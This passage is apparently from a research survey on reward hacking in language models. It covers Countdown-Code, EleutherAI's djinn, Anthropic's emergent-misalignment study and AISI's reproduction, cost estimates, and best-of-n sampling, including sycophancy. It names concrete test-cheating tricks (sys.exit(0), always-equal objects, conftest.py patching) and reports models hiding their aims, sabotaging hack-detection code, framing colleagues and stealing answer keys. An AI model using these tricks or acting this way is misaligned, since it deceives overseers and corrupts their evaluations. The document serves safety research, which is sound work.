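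A second set of runs varied the difficulty of the visible task. The word "silver" took over after 38 steps when the model had to meet every requirement to score at all, after 47 when it had to meet only the easiest one, and after 77 when it could improve its score gradually on seven requirements. The longest delay is about twice the shortest, which agrees with the findings on hard programming problems. Smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

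This design is good for studying how quickly training amplifies a rare output, and researchers can use it to try out ideas before paying for larger runs. It is less useful for studying cheating, because the experimenters directly reward the model for writing a harmless word, "silver". The model does not have to get around a check or pretend to have solved anything, so learning to write the word does not show that it would look for a flaw in a grader.

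Prime Intellect also started a programme called Sprints, which offers free runs on this model for approved experiments. Participants must publish their environment and hypotheses. The company announced more than $5,000 in credits as prizes for the most innovative projects. Free runs make it easier to use many seeds, but they encourage researchers to use a model that may be too small to show more complicated kinds of hacking.

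### Countdown-Code and cheating in the fine-tuning data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a model can cheat more openly. It uses the same arithmetic game as *TinyZero* but presents it as two files, one for the solution and one for the test, and the model has to return both. The model can solve the puzzle, change the target number to one it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

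During training, the model earns a reward whenever the test passes. The researchers separately check whether it solved the original puzzle, so they can count hacks exactly without a judge. This check takes almost no computing.

The researchers first trained eight models from the Qwen and Llama families directly with reinforcement learning. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Each model was trained only once, so these results don't show how often any one model would hack if the researchers repeated its training.

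The team then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. It had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of them were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the hacking rate rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Neither model had learned to hack without the fine-tuning.

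A control run supports the explanation that the 1.2% caused this, rather than fine-tuning itself. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

After the same fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. But Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% in a further test with only 2,000 examples, 5% of them hacks. That data contained 100 hacks, compared with about 187 in the larger set, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than the number.

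The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of cheating in that data, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number. Only the runs without contaminated data can therefore show what cheating a model learns from reinforcement learning alone. The other runs show how training can bring out a behaviour that the model picked up earlier from data that wasn't meant to teach it.

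A small academic group could afford this. Khalifa and colleagues used two older GPUs (A40s), and no experiment took more than 60 hours, so each used at most 120 GPU-hours. The cost is low because the task is simple and the check is exact. However, the environment covers only obvious, single-step cheating, and the prompt makes tampering with the test file easy by asking the model to return it.

### Why EleutherAI's models rarely hacked

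*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a case in which researchers spent their budget on reinforcement learning and found very little hacking. The group built a testbed called djinn with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and the problem descriptions include specifications or error messages from which a model could work out the flaw.

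The group focused on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were good at programming and fitted its budget. It tried different training settings, different mixtures of exploits, and giving the models several attempts at each problem, with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty solutions that passed a weak test.

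This appears to conflict with Wong's result for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The number of exploits may explain the difference, though neither group tested this. Wong's loophole works on all 992 problems, so what the policy learns from one successful hack applies to all of them. In djinn, each type of exploit covers an average of 29 problems. A batch of 16 prompts would include a given type less than once per step, and learning that exploit would not help with most of the others.

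Researchers can use Wong's environment to study how one successful trick spreads, and djinn to test whether a model develops a general habit of looking for flaws. A model that hacks in every run of a study with a single loophole may not hack in a more varied environment. EleutherAI's result also doesn't show that Qwen models are safe, since longer training or a larger batch might have produced more hacking.

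EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the 13 other types. When prompted to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The group chose GPT-OSS for its next reinforcement learning experiments.

This kind of quick comparison may help researchers avoid spending their budget on a model that is slow to hack. But results from a model chosen because it hacks readily will overstate how common hacking is in other models. When EleutherAI made the switch, it was also still a guess that the fine-tuning result would predict behaviour under reinforcement learning.

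In all these environments, the researchers created the loophole themselves. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead used the original tests from MBPP, a public collection of programming problems. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time, so a policy can learn to produce them. Zhang planned the experiment in advance and kept the tasks, seeds and computing budget the same in both groups of runs, so that only the tests differed. Flaws like these are closer to the mistakes developers make in practice, but the researcher does not know beforehand whether they are large enough for a policy to find, and a run costs the same whether or not it finds them.

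## Anthropic's production result and its open reproduction

The small experiments measured whether a policy learned to cheat on its training task. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also became deceptive and willing to cause harm in situations unrelated to code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with open models in March 2026. Its models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment was much weaker and varied from run to run.

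Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o offline on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same effect after reinforcement learning.

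### How Anthropic set up the experiment

MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a pretrained model and gave it knowledge of three ways to cheat on tests of Python code:

- The program can call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the test run and reports success before any test has checked the answer.
- It can return an "always-equal" object, which counts as equal to anything, including the correct answer.
- It can add a file named `conftest.py`, which the testing tool loads automatically, and use it to report failed tests as passed.

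In the prompted setting, the system prompt described these hacks. In the other setting, the team used synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, blog posts and research papers, that mention a chosen fact, and researchers continue pretraining the model under study on them. The trained model then tends to behave as if it had learned the fact from ordinary text. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a typical procedure, in which one model suggests document types and ideas for each, and a cheaper model writes the text.

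Such documents can make hacks more common before reinforcement learning begins. EleutherAI measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, using AISI's documents and about 3,000 of its own. According to its notes on the resulting model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), the documents raised the share of successful hacks from 0.9% to 2.1% when the prompt asked for hacking. If every problem had these rates, the share of groups of 16 with at least one hack would rise from 13% to 29%.

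MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained the model on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to these hacks. They also tested it in six situations unrelated to those tasks:

| Test | What the model faces |
|---|---|
| Goals | A question about what its goals are |
| Betley questions | Open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world |
| Alignment questions | Questions about oversight, autonomy and deception |
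| Monitor disruption | News that its employer is about to install a monitor that can read its thoughts |
| Exfiltration offer | A hidden message offering to copy its weights out of the company |
| Frame colleague | A chance to expand its own role by inventing a colleague's rule violation |

### What spread beyond the coding tasks

Misalignment rose on all six tests. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding its real aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The training had not rewarded either behaviour.

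Three countermeasures worked. Preventing the model from hacking during training also prevented the misalignment, which is the best evidence that the hacking caused it. More varied safety training through RLHF also helped. Inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, cut misalignment by 75–90% even though the model still hacked. A prompt that strictly forbade hacking increased misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

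Standard RLHF with chat-style prompts was less effective. The model behaved well in conversation afterwards but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools, so testing it only in conversation would not have revealed the problem.

The paper describes the hacks, the prompts and the mixtures of documents in detail, but omits the model's size and the GPU-hours. Anthropic has not released the model's weights or its production environments. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what the experiment cost, or check whether the result depends on something particular to Claude.

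### The reproduction with open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B. They chose Olmo because its published checkpoints let them insert the documents before any post-training. They had to start from the finished models for GPT-OSS.

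The team used programming problems from CodeContests and removed those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. This made honest success rare, which favours hacking. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and using the right format for reasoning earned 1. The team trained LoRA weights with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

In the prompted setting, the system prompt explained the hacks but told the model not to use them. The team trained each of the four models with KL penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all of them learned to hack under most of these penalties.

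In the document setting, the team fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents and then on 100,000 ordinary conversations to teach or restore basic chat skills. It then ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and no mention of hacks in the prompt, using two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Documents have worked on models other than Olmo, despite the GPT-OSS result. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used the same three hacks with Qwen2.5-Coder at 7B and 14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. After 500 steps of GRPO, all four had learned to hack from documents alone. They favoured different hacks, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned later and hacked less often than the others. The study looked at how hacks spread from one coding agent to another and did not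 test for broad misalignment.

Because of a configuration error, AISI ran a third setting in which the document-trained models also saw the prompt describing the hacks. All four learned to hack, and one of these runs had the highest misalignment score.

### Misalignment that came mostly from one test

AISI averaged each model's results over the six tests. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, gives the average without the test in which the model can frame a colleague.

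| Setting | Model | Average of six tests | Frame colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no KL penalty | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Prompt, no KL penalty | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
| Prompt, no KL penalty | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Documents, seed 1 | Olmo 7B | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Documents, seed 2 | Olmo 7B | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Documents, seed 1 | Olmo 32B | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
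| Documents, seed 2 | Olmo 32B | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Both, seed 1 | Olmo 7B | 10.1% | 44% | 3.4% |
| Both, seed 2 | Olmo 7B | 14.8% | 71% | 3.6% |

A model that frames a colleague in 71% of trials is clearly misaligned in that situation. But judging by the published averages, all these models scored about zero on the goals question and the exfiltration offer. Anthropic's model, by contrast, reasoned about hiding its aims in half of its answers to the goals question.

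Some of the misalignment had causes other than hacking. Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. In the document setting, Olmo 32B scored significantly higher for misalignment than its control. Olmo 7B's scores were higher, but the evidence was less clear because its control had also become somewhat misaligned. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, document training raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began.

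Anthropic avoided this by diluting its documents. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues had to use a particular set of documents and mix it with 99 times as many ordinary ones to keep misalignment unchanged before reinforcement learning. AISI's main runs used undiluted documents.

Chance in the document stage can also have a large effect on misalignment scores. *Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026), an informal project done over a few days, fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B twice on documents like AISI's. Before any reinforcement learning, the average misalignment score was 6.2% with one seed and 14.2% with the other, compared with 2.3% for the original model. AISI's two seeds for each model started from the same document-trained model, so they do not measure this variation. Researchers would need to repeat the document stage as well to attribute a score of 12.8% to hacking.

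### Hacking that collapsed and came back

In several of AISI's longer runs, the reward fell to nearly zero after the model had learned to hack. With further training, the model learned to hack again, more robustly. The clearest case was Olmo 32B on APPS, another collection of programming problems. The team could not explain the pattern and could not rule out a fault in the training.

A researcher who ended such a run during the collapse would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped hacking for good. The collapse may also matter for misalignment. In all but one run, AISI tested a checkpoint from just after hacking first peaked, so the scores provide little evidence about what happened later.

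Ordinarily, little should change after hacking peaks, because groups in which every rollout hacks provide no learning signal. In their own experiment, Jose and Stastny found that misalignment stayed flat once hacking reached about 100%. A collapse could restart learning, because groups would again contain both successes and failures. Testing checkpoints saved before the collapse and after the recovery would show whether misalignment grows the second time, and would require no new training.

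### What the reproduction probably cost

AISI reports token counts for the two fine-tuning stages but no GPU-hours, so the GPU-hours and cost below are estimates. Two passes over the documents totaled about 150 million tokens, and the conversations totaled about 216 million. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If an H100 runs at 43% of its top speed, as in Ai2's pretraining, the two stages take about 10 GPU-hours for Olmo 7B and 46 for Olmo 32B. All four models need about 70 GPU-hours in total, which costs less than $300 at $3.99 per GPU-hour.

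Reinforcement learning cost far more. The estimate below scales Wong's Qwen3-4B run, which took 12 GPU-hours for 51,200 rollouts, by the number of parameters each model uses per token. It covers 28 runs in the three settings and six more runs of Olmo 7B with different prompts.

| Model | Parameters used per token | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 7B | 21 | 13 | 273 |
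| Olmo 32B | 32B | 96 | 7 | 672 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.6B | 11 | 7 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.1B | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| Total | | | 34 | 1,127 |

That comes to about $4,500. Wong switched off the model's reasoning, whereas AISI's models reasoned before writing code. If reasoning made the rollouts four times as expensive, the cost would be about $18,000. The figure for GPT-OSS 120B is probably too low either way, because all its weights must fit in memory even though it uses few of them at a time.

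The estimate leaves out the controls, failed runs, sandboxes, judge fees, and another set of runs that compared ways of describing the hacks. In Wong's project, the published runs accounted for about a third of the GPU spending. The same ratio would put AISI's total between $13,500 and $54,000.

### Later attempts

Jose and Stastny, at the non-profit Redwood Research, did find emergent misalignment in an open model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, for just 24 steps with a batch size of 4. The prompt described the hacks. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to hack.

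Excluding the monitor-disruption test, which critics consider unrealistic, the average misalignment score rose slightly in the prompted setting, from 0.265 to 0.298. It rose much more in a model first trained on documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, from 0.298 before reinforcement learning to 0.432 after the model learned to hack. When the environment had no loopholes, that model's score rose to 0.334.

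Jose and Stastny had written these documents to prevent misalignment. In interviews, the model approved of reward hacking, as they intended, but learning to hack still made it more misaligned. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and bad character instead of breaking it. In a further experiment, documents created a new link between hacking and judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, its ethical reasoning focused more on consequences.

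In the informal project with Qwen3-30B-A3B, reinforcement learning produced little misalignment. The model mostly wrote the expected answers into its code instead of using the hacks described in the documents. Doing so took no special knowledge, so the run was a weak test of whether those hacks cause misalignment.

Researchers in the MATS programme trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, without documents or hints. They used many kinds of coding environment that required different hacks. Both models learned to hack often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But both scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training.

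Anthropic later found narrower misalignment. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 hackable production environments. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to score highly by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. MacDiarmid and Wright worked on both Anthropic studies, so production environments and Anthropic's own methods do not guarantee the broad misalignment reported in the 2025 paper.

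### Why the open models were less misaligned

Of the possible explanations, the cheapest to test is the judge that decides whether an answer is misaligned. AISI found that the original judges sometimes marked gibberish or confused answers as misaligned, which is more of a problem with small models than with Claude. It replaced them with a single judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which flags only clear malice, power-seeking or deception. Scoring the same answers from both Anthropic's and AISI's models with the original judges and with Opus 4.6 would show how much the choice of judge matters, with no new training. The judge probably isn't the whole explanation, because misjudged answers cannot account for the difference between 15% and 71% on the same test with the same judge.

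The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. AISI added sentences to the prompt of a misaligned Olmo 32B model, and those that mentioned evaluation reduced misalignment more than instructions to behave well did. The team had little confidence in this result because the differences were small and it had tried only two models.

AISI suggested that the KL penalty might weaken misalignment. With a higher penalty, the models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. The team suggested that such a model has only memorized the hack, so it has not learned to think of itself as a cheat. Consistent with this, another researcher deleted the reasoning from a released checkpoint's answers, and the checkpoint still hacked in all 20 samples.

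However, the published scores do not support a large effect. Olmo 7B averaged 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with a penalty of 0.02. Each average comes from a single run, so a proper test might involve training Olmo 7B with ten seeds at each setting. By the estimate above, that would take 420 GPU-hours and cost about $1,700.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to behave well, which could explain why it did not learn to hack from documents alone. But a model can still learn to hack after such training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught GPT-OSS 20B a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded hacking in coding environments. The model still learned to hack on coding tasks, but it hacked less than the original GPT-OSS on simple writing tasks, so training on these rules may have limited how far hacking spread beyond coding.

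Other evidence complicates this explanation. Llama-3.3-70B became misaligned in Jose and Stastny's experiment even though Meta had already post-trained it. The MATS researchers also found that GPT-OSS and Kimi become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. Olmo allows a cleaner comparison because Ai2 has released the same model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Running the prompted experiment on the 7B model, with ten seeds from each of these three checkpoints, would cost about $2,500.

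Researchers disagree about whether a wider range of hacks leads to more misalignment. AISI suspects that it would, because a model can memorize three hacks that always work, but a wider range would force it to learn a general habit of looking for exploits. The MATS result suggests otherwise, since their models encountered a wider range and stayed aligned outside tasks with a score. Qi and colleagues' model also learned to pursue high scores without becoming malicious everywhere.

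A fair test would vary the number of hacks while keeping the share of hackable problems the same. It would also need to ensure that the models learn to hack in every condition. Otherwise, a study could mistake a failure to learn hacking for a failure of hacking to spread. In EleutherAI's experiments with its document-trained Qwen3-8B, hacking took over within tens of steps when the training problems were rich in the three types of exploit the model already tended to use, but not when those problems were diluted with others.

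The documents may have contributed by teaching the model to see "reward hacking" as a single trait with a bad reputation. Jose and Stastny's larger effect after document training fits this, but MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment in the prompted setting, so documents are not necessary for it. The MATS researchers changed the model, the environments and the source of knowledge at once. Training one model in the same environments with documents, with hints and with neither would isolate the effect of the source of knowledge.

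Model size is the hardest factor to test. Within the Olmo family, the larger model was more misaligned in the prompted setting without a KL penalty, but less misaligned in the document setting. Kimi K2.5 is far larger than either and showed almost no misalignment. Olmo 32B may also be a poor subject for this research, since fine-tuning it on insecure code, the original method of inducing emergent misalignment, raised its average score by only about 4 points.

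Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from that of the environments by training its own pretrained model on AISI's released coding problems. Strong misalignment would point to the model or Anthropic's training methods as the cause, and weak misalignment to the production environments. Outside researchers cannot run this experiment on any budget because they do not have the model's weights.

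## Best-of-n sampling as a substitute

Researchers can use best-of-n sampling to get higher-scoring answers from a model without training it. They draw n answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Increasing n favours high-scoring answers more strongly, much as longer training would. If the reward is flawed, the selected answers may reveal the flaw before researchers pay for reinforcement learning.

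The standard comparison of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning is the OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Overoptimization happens when a policy's score from a reward model keeps rising while the actual quality of its answers stalls or falls.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization directly would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of the comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with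 the gold model.

This design measures how badly the proxies imitate the gold model. It leaves out the gold model's own mistakes about what people want.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, so the trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

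### The two curves

Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss from overoptimization. Each method has its own values of α and β, and β was smaller for larger proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and fall back to its starting value at 25 nats.

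The evidence for the best-of-n formula is strong, because the team chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. It implies an infinite slope at the start of training, but the team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

For the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning produced both less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-n. Training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which also adds to the KL divergence, so six nats of training is not equivalent to six nats of best-of-n. The methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. Proxy score is therefore a better basis than KL divergence for comparing the two.

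*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70B gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues found the same growth when they reweighted the sampled answers to approximate an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty. But this calculation used the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so it can't show what a policy would discover in a real training run. They leave that test to future work.

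### How much pressure sampling can apply

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple upper bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by n × u^(n−1), so the best answers become almost n times as likely. The average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

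Gao and colleagues used the formula as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is an upper bound. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however large n is, because that is the value when the same answer is always chosen.

The table applies the bound to 200 prompts of 200 tokens each, with answers of 2,000 tokens. The costs use Tinker's November 2026 prices for Qwen3-8B and exclude scoring.

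| n | Maximum KL (nats) | Answers generated | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 3,200 | $3.96 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 25,600 | $31.72 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 200,000 | $247.80 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 12 million | $14,868 |
| 1.3 billion | 20.0 | 264 billion | $327 million |

Sampling can therefore imitate light or moderate optimization, up to about 6 nats on a small budget and 10 on a large one. That can be enough to see a reward model's peak and the start of the decline. In the invented example, reaching the peak at 6.25 nats takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, while returning to the starting score would take about 200 billion. Training has no such limit, and without a KL penalty, the divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

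Sampling isn't always cheaper than training, either. Once n exceeds about 230, it costs more than the 100-step Qwen3-8B run priced earlier at $56.50. The saving comes from reusing the sampled answers to test several reward functions. Training on ten reward functions with three seeds each would take 30 runs and cost $1,695, but all ten can score the same stored answers.

A researcher can also use the stored answers to calculate the average result for any smaller n. With four answers and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The highest-scoring answer is selected in three of them, the next in two, the third in one and the lowest in none. Weighting their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 gives the average without sampling more answers.

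Scoring can cancel out these savings. A judge that costs $0.002 per answer would add $400 for each reward tested on 200,000 answers. Best-of-n also needs n samples for each optimized answer, unless the researcher fine-tunes the model on the selected samples.

### Sycophancy under sampling and training

Safety researchers have used best-of-n sampling to test whether preference models reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected among them with the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They also measured sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

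Mimicry, in which a user attributes a poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the mistake, fell under best-of-n but rose during reinforcement learning. The starting models and prompts also differed, and n = 32 applies at most 2.5 nats of pressure, so the experiment does not show that the choice of method caused the difference.

Results from both methods suggested that the preference model rated sycophantic answers too highly. Reinforcement learning did not remove the sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling gave less sycophantic answers when the team began the conversation scored by the preference model with a request for truthfulness.

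Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning should agree. They prove that both make a behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Best-of-n weights answers by a power of their rank, while ideal training with a KL penalty weights them by an exponential function of the reward.

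For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO also became more sycophantic than it was before training. But they report the PPO result only for all prompts together, so that result doesn't show that average scores predict the effect of training on each kind of prompt.

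Average scores can also mislead, as one of their counterexamples shows. In an adapted version, half of a model's answers agree with the user and score 1. Of the corrections, 1% are excellent and score 10, and the rest score 0. The average correction scores only 0.1, so weak optimization favours agreement, but strong optimization finds the excellent corrections:

| n | Selected answers that agree with the user |
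|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 92% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

A researcher who stopped at n = 16 would predict the wrong outcome for a long training run.

Studies may disagree partly because of their tests, many of which count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate does not separate how far the objection moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training mainly changes the firmness. The mimicry test does not depend on changed answers, so this criticism does not explain Sharma and colleagues' result.

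### Reward hacking without training

Best-of-n can cause reward hacking by itself. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the proxy is likely to have overrated the top-scoring answer among thousands. They tested this with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some settings, the true reward rose and then fell as n grew, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

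In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems also rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that control robots, where selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores as n grew.

A common remedy is soft best-of-n, which chooses at random among the n answers but gives higher-scoring answers a better chance. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that it helps most when the proxy is poor. It helped only modestly in the robot study, where no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

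Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, a closer imitation of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many samples, and keeps the best. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized policy's at the same average reward. Researchers can then explore many penalty strengths without training a model for each. However, real training usually uses raw scores, which are rarely spread so evenly.

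### What an unchanged model cannot reveal

Best-of-n chooses only among answers that the starting model already produces. In principle, a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the practical question is whether anyone can afford enough samples to find a rare exploit.

In Wong's experiment, Qwen3-4B tried to hack in 0.09% of answers before training and hacked in 79% after. If every problem had the same starting rate, every attempt worked and no honest answer scored as well, best-of-n would need about 1,700 samples per problem to reach 79%. Wong's training run used 51,200 rollouts, which would be enough for only about 30 problems.

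The difference grows when an exploit requires several unusual moves. If two moves each occur in one of every 1,000 samples, they occur together in about one in a million. But if the first move earns some reward by itself, training can make it common, and the policy then only has to find the second. The cheating that Wu and Tang observed also developed in stages, and samples from their starting models would have shown mostly the failed early attempts.

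Even with a perfect grader, best-of-n sampling can only select from the answers the model produces. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers per prompt from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then chose among them with an ideal grader that always preferred truthful answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% when they used Claude 2's preference model.

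Best-of-n also can't show how behaviour spreads to other tasks, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Selecting coding answers in which the model cheats doesn't change how it answers questions about its goals. Best-of-n therefore can't reproduce the emergent misalignment that Anthropic reported, however large n is.

Training can make later sampling less useful. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in the quality of best-of-n results at large n after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The drop probably happens because the trained model gives less varied answers. Best-of-n sampling from the original model would not reveal this loss of variety.

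### A first test of a reward function

Best-of-n is most useful before training, when the reward is still easy to change. For about $32 at the prices above, a researcher can draw 128 answers to each of 200 prompts, score them with the proposed reward and check the highest-scoring answers with an independent grader. If the grader's ratings fall as n rises, the reward needs fixing, and the researcher can test the new version on the same answers.

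Researchers can also screen the judge that will supply the reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta searched 3,602 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They chose 20 and wrote two sets of grading instructions for each, one emphasizing the value and the other its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each set.

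The screening predicted the direction of the effect. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement with users in all 20 pairs. With 20 randomly chosen values, agreement increased in some pairs and decreased in others. But measuring how large the effect was and how slowly it developed required training. The average gap was 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

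Finding an exploit with best-of-n sampling is much more informative than finding none. Training may well find any exploit that sampling does. But if 1,000 samples contain no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, more than three times the rate from which Wong's policy learned to hack.

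## Offline training as a substitute

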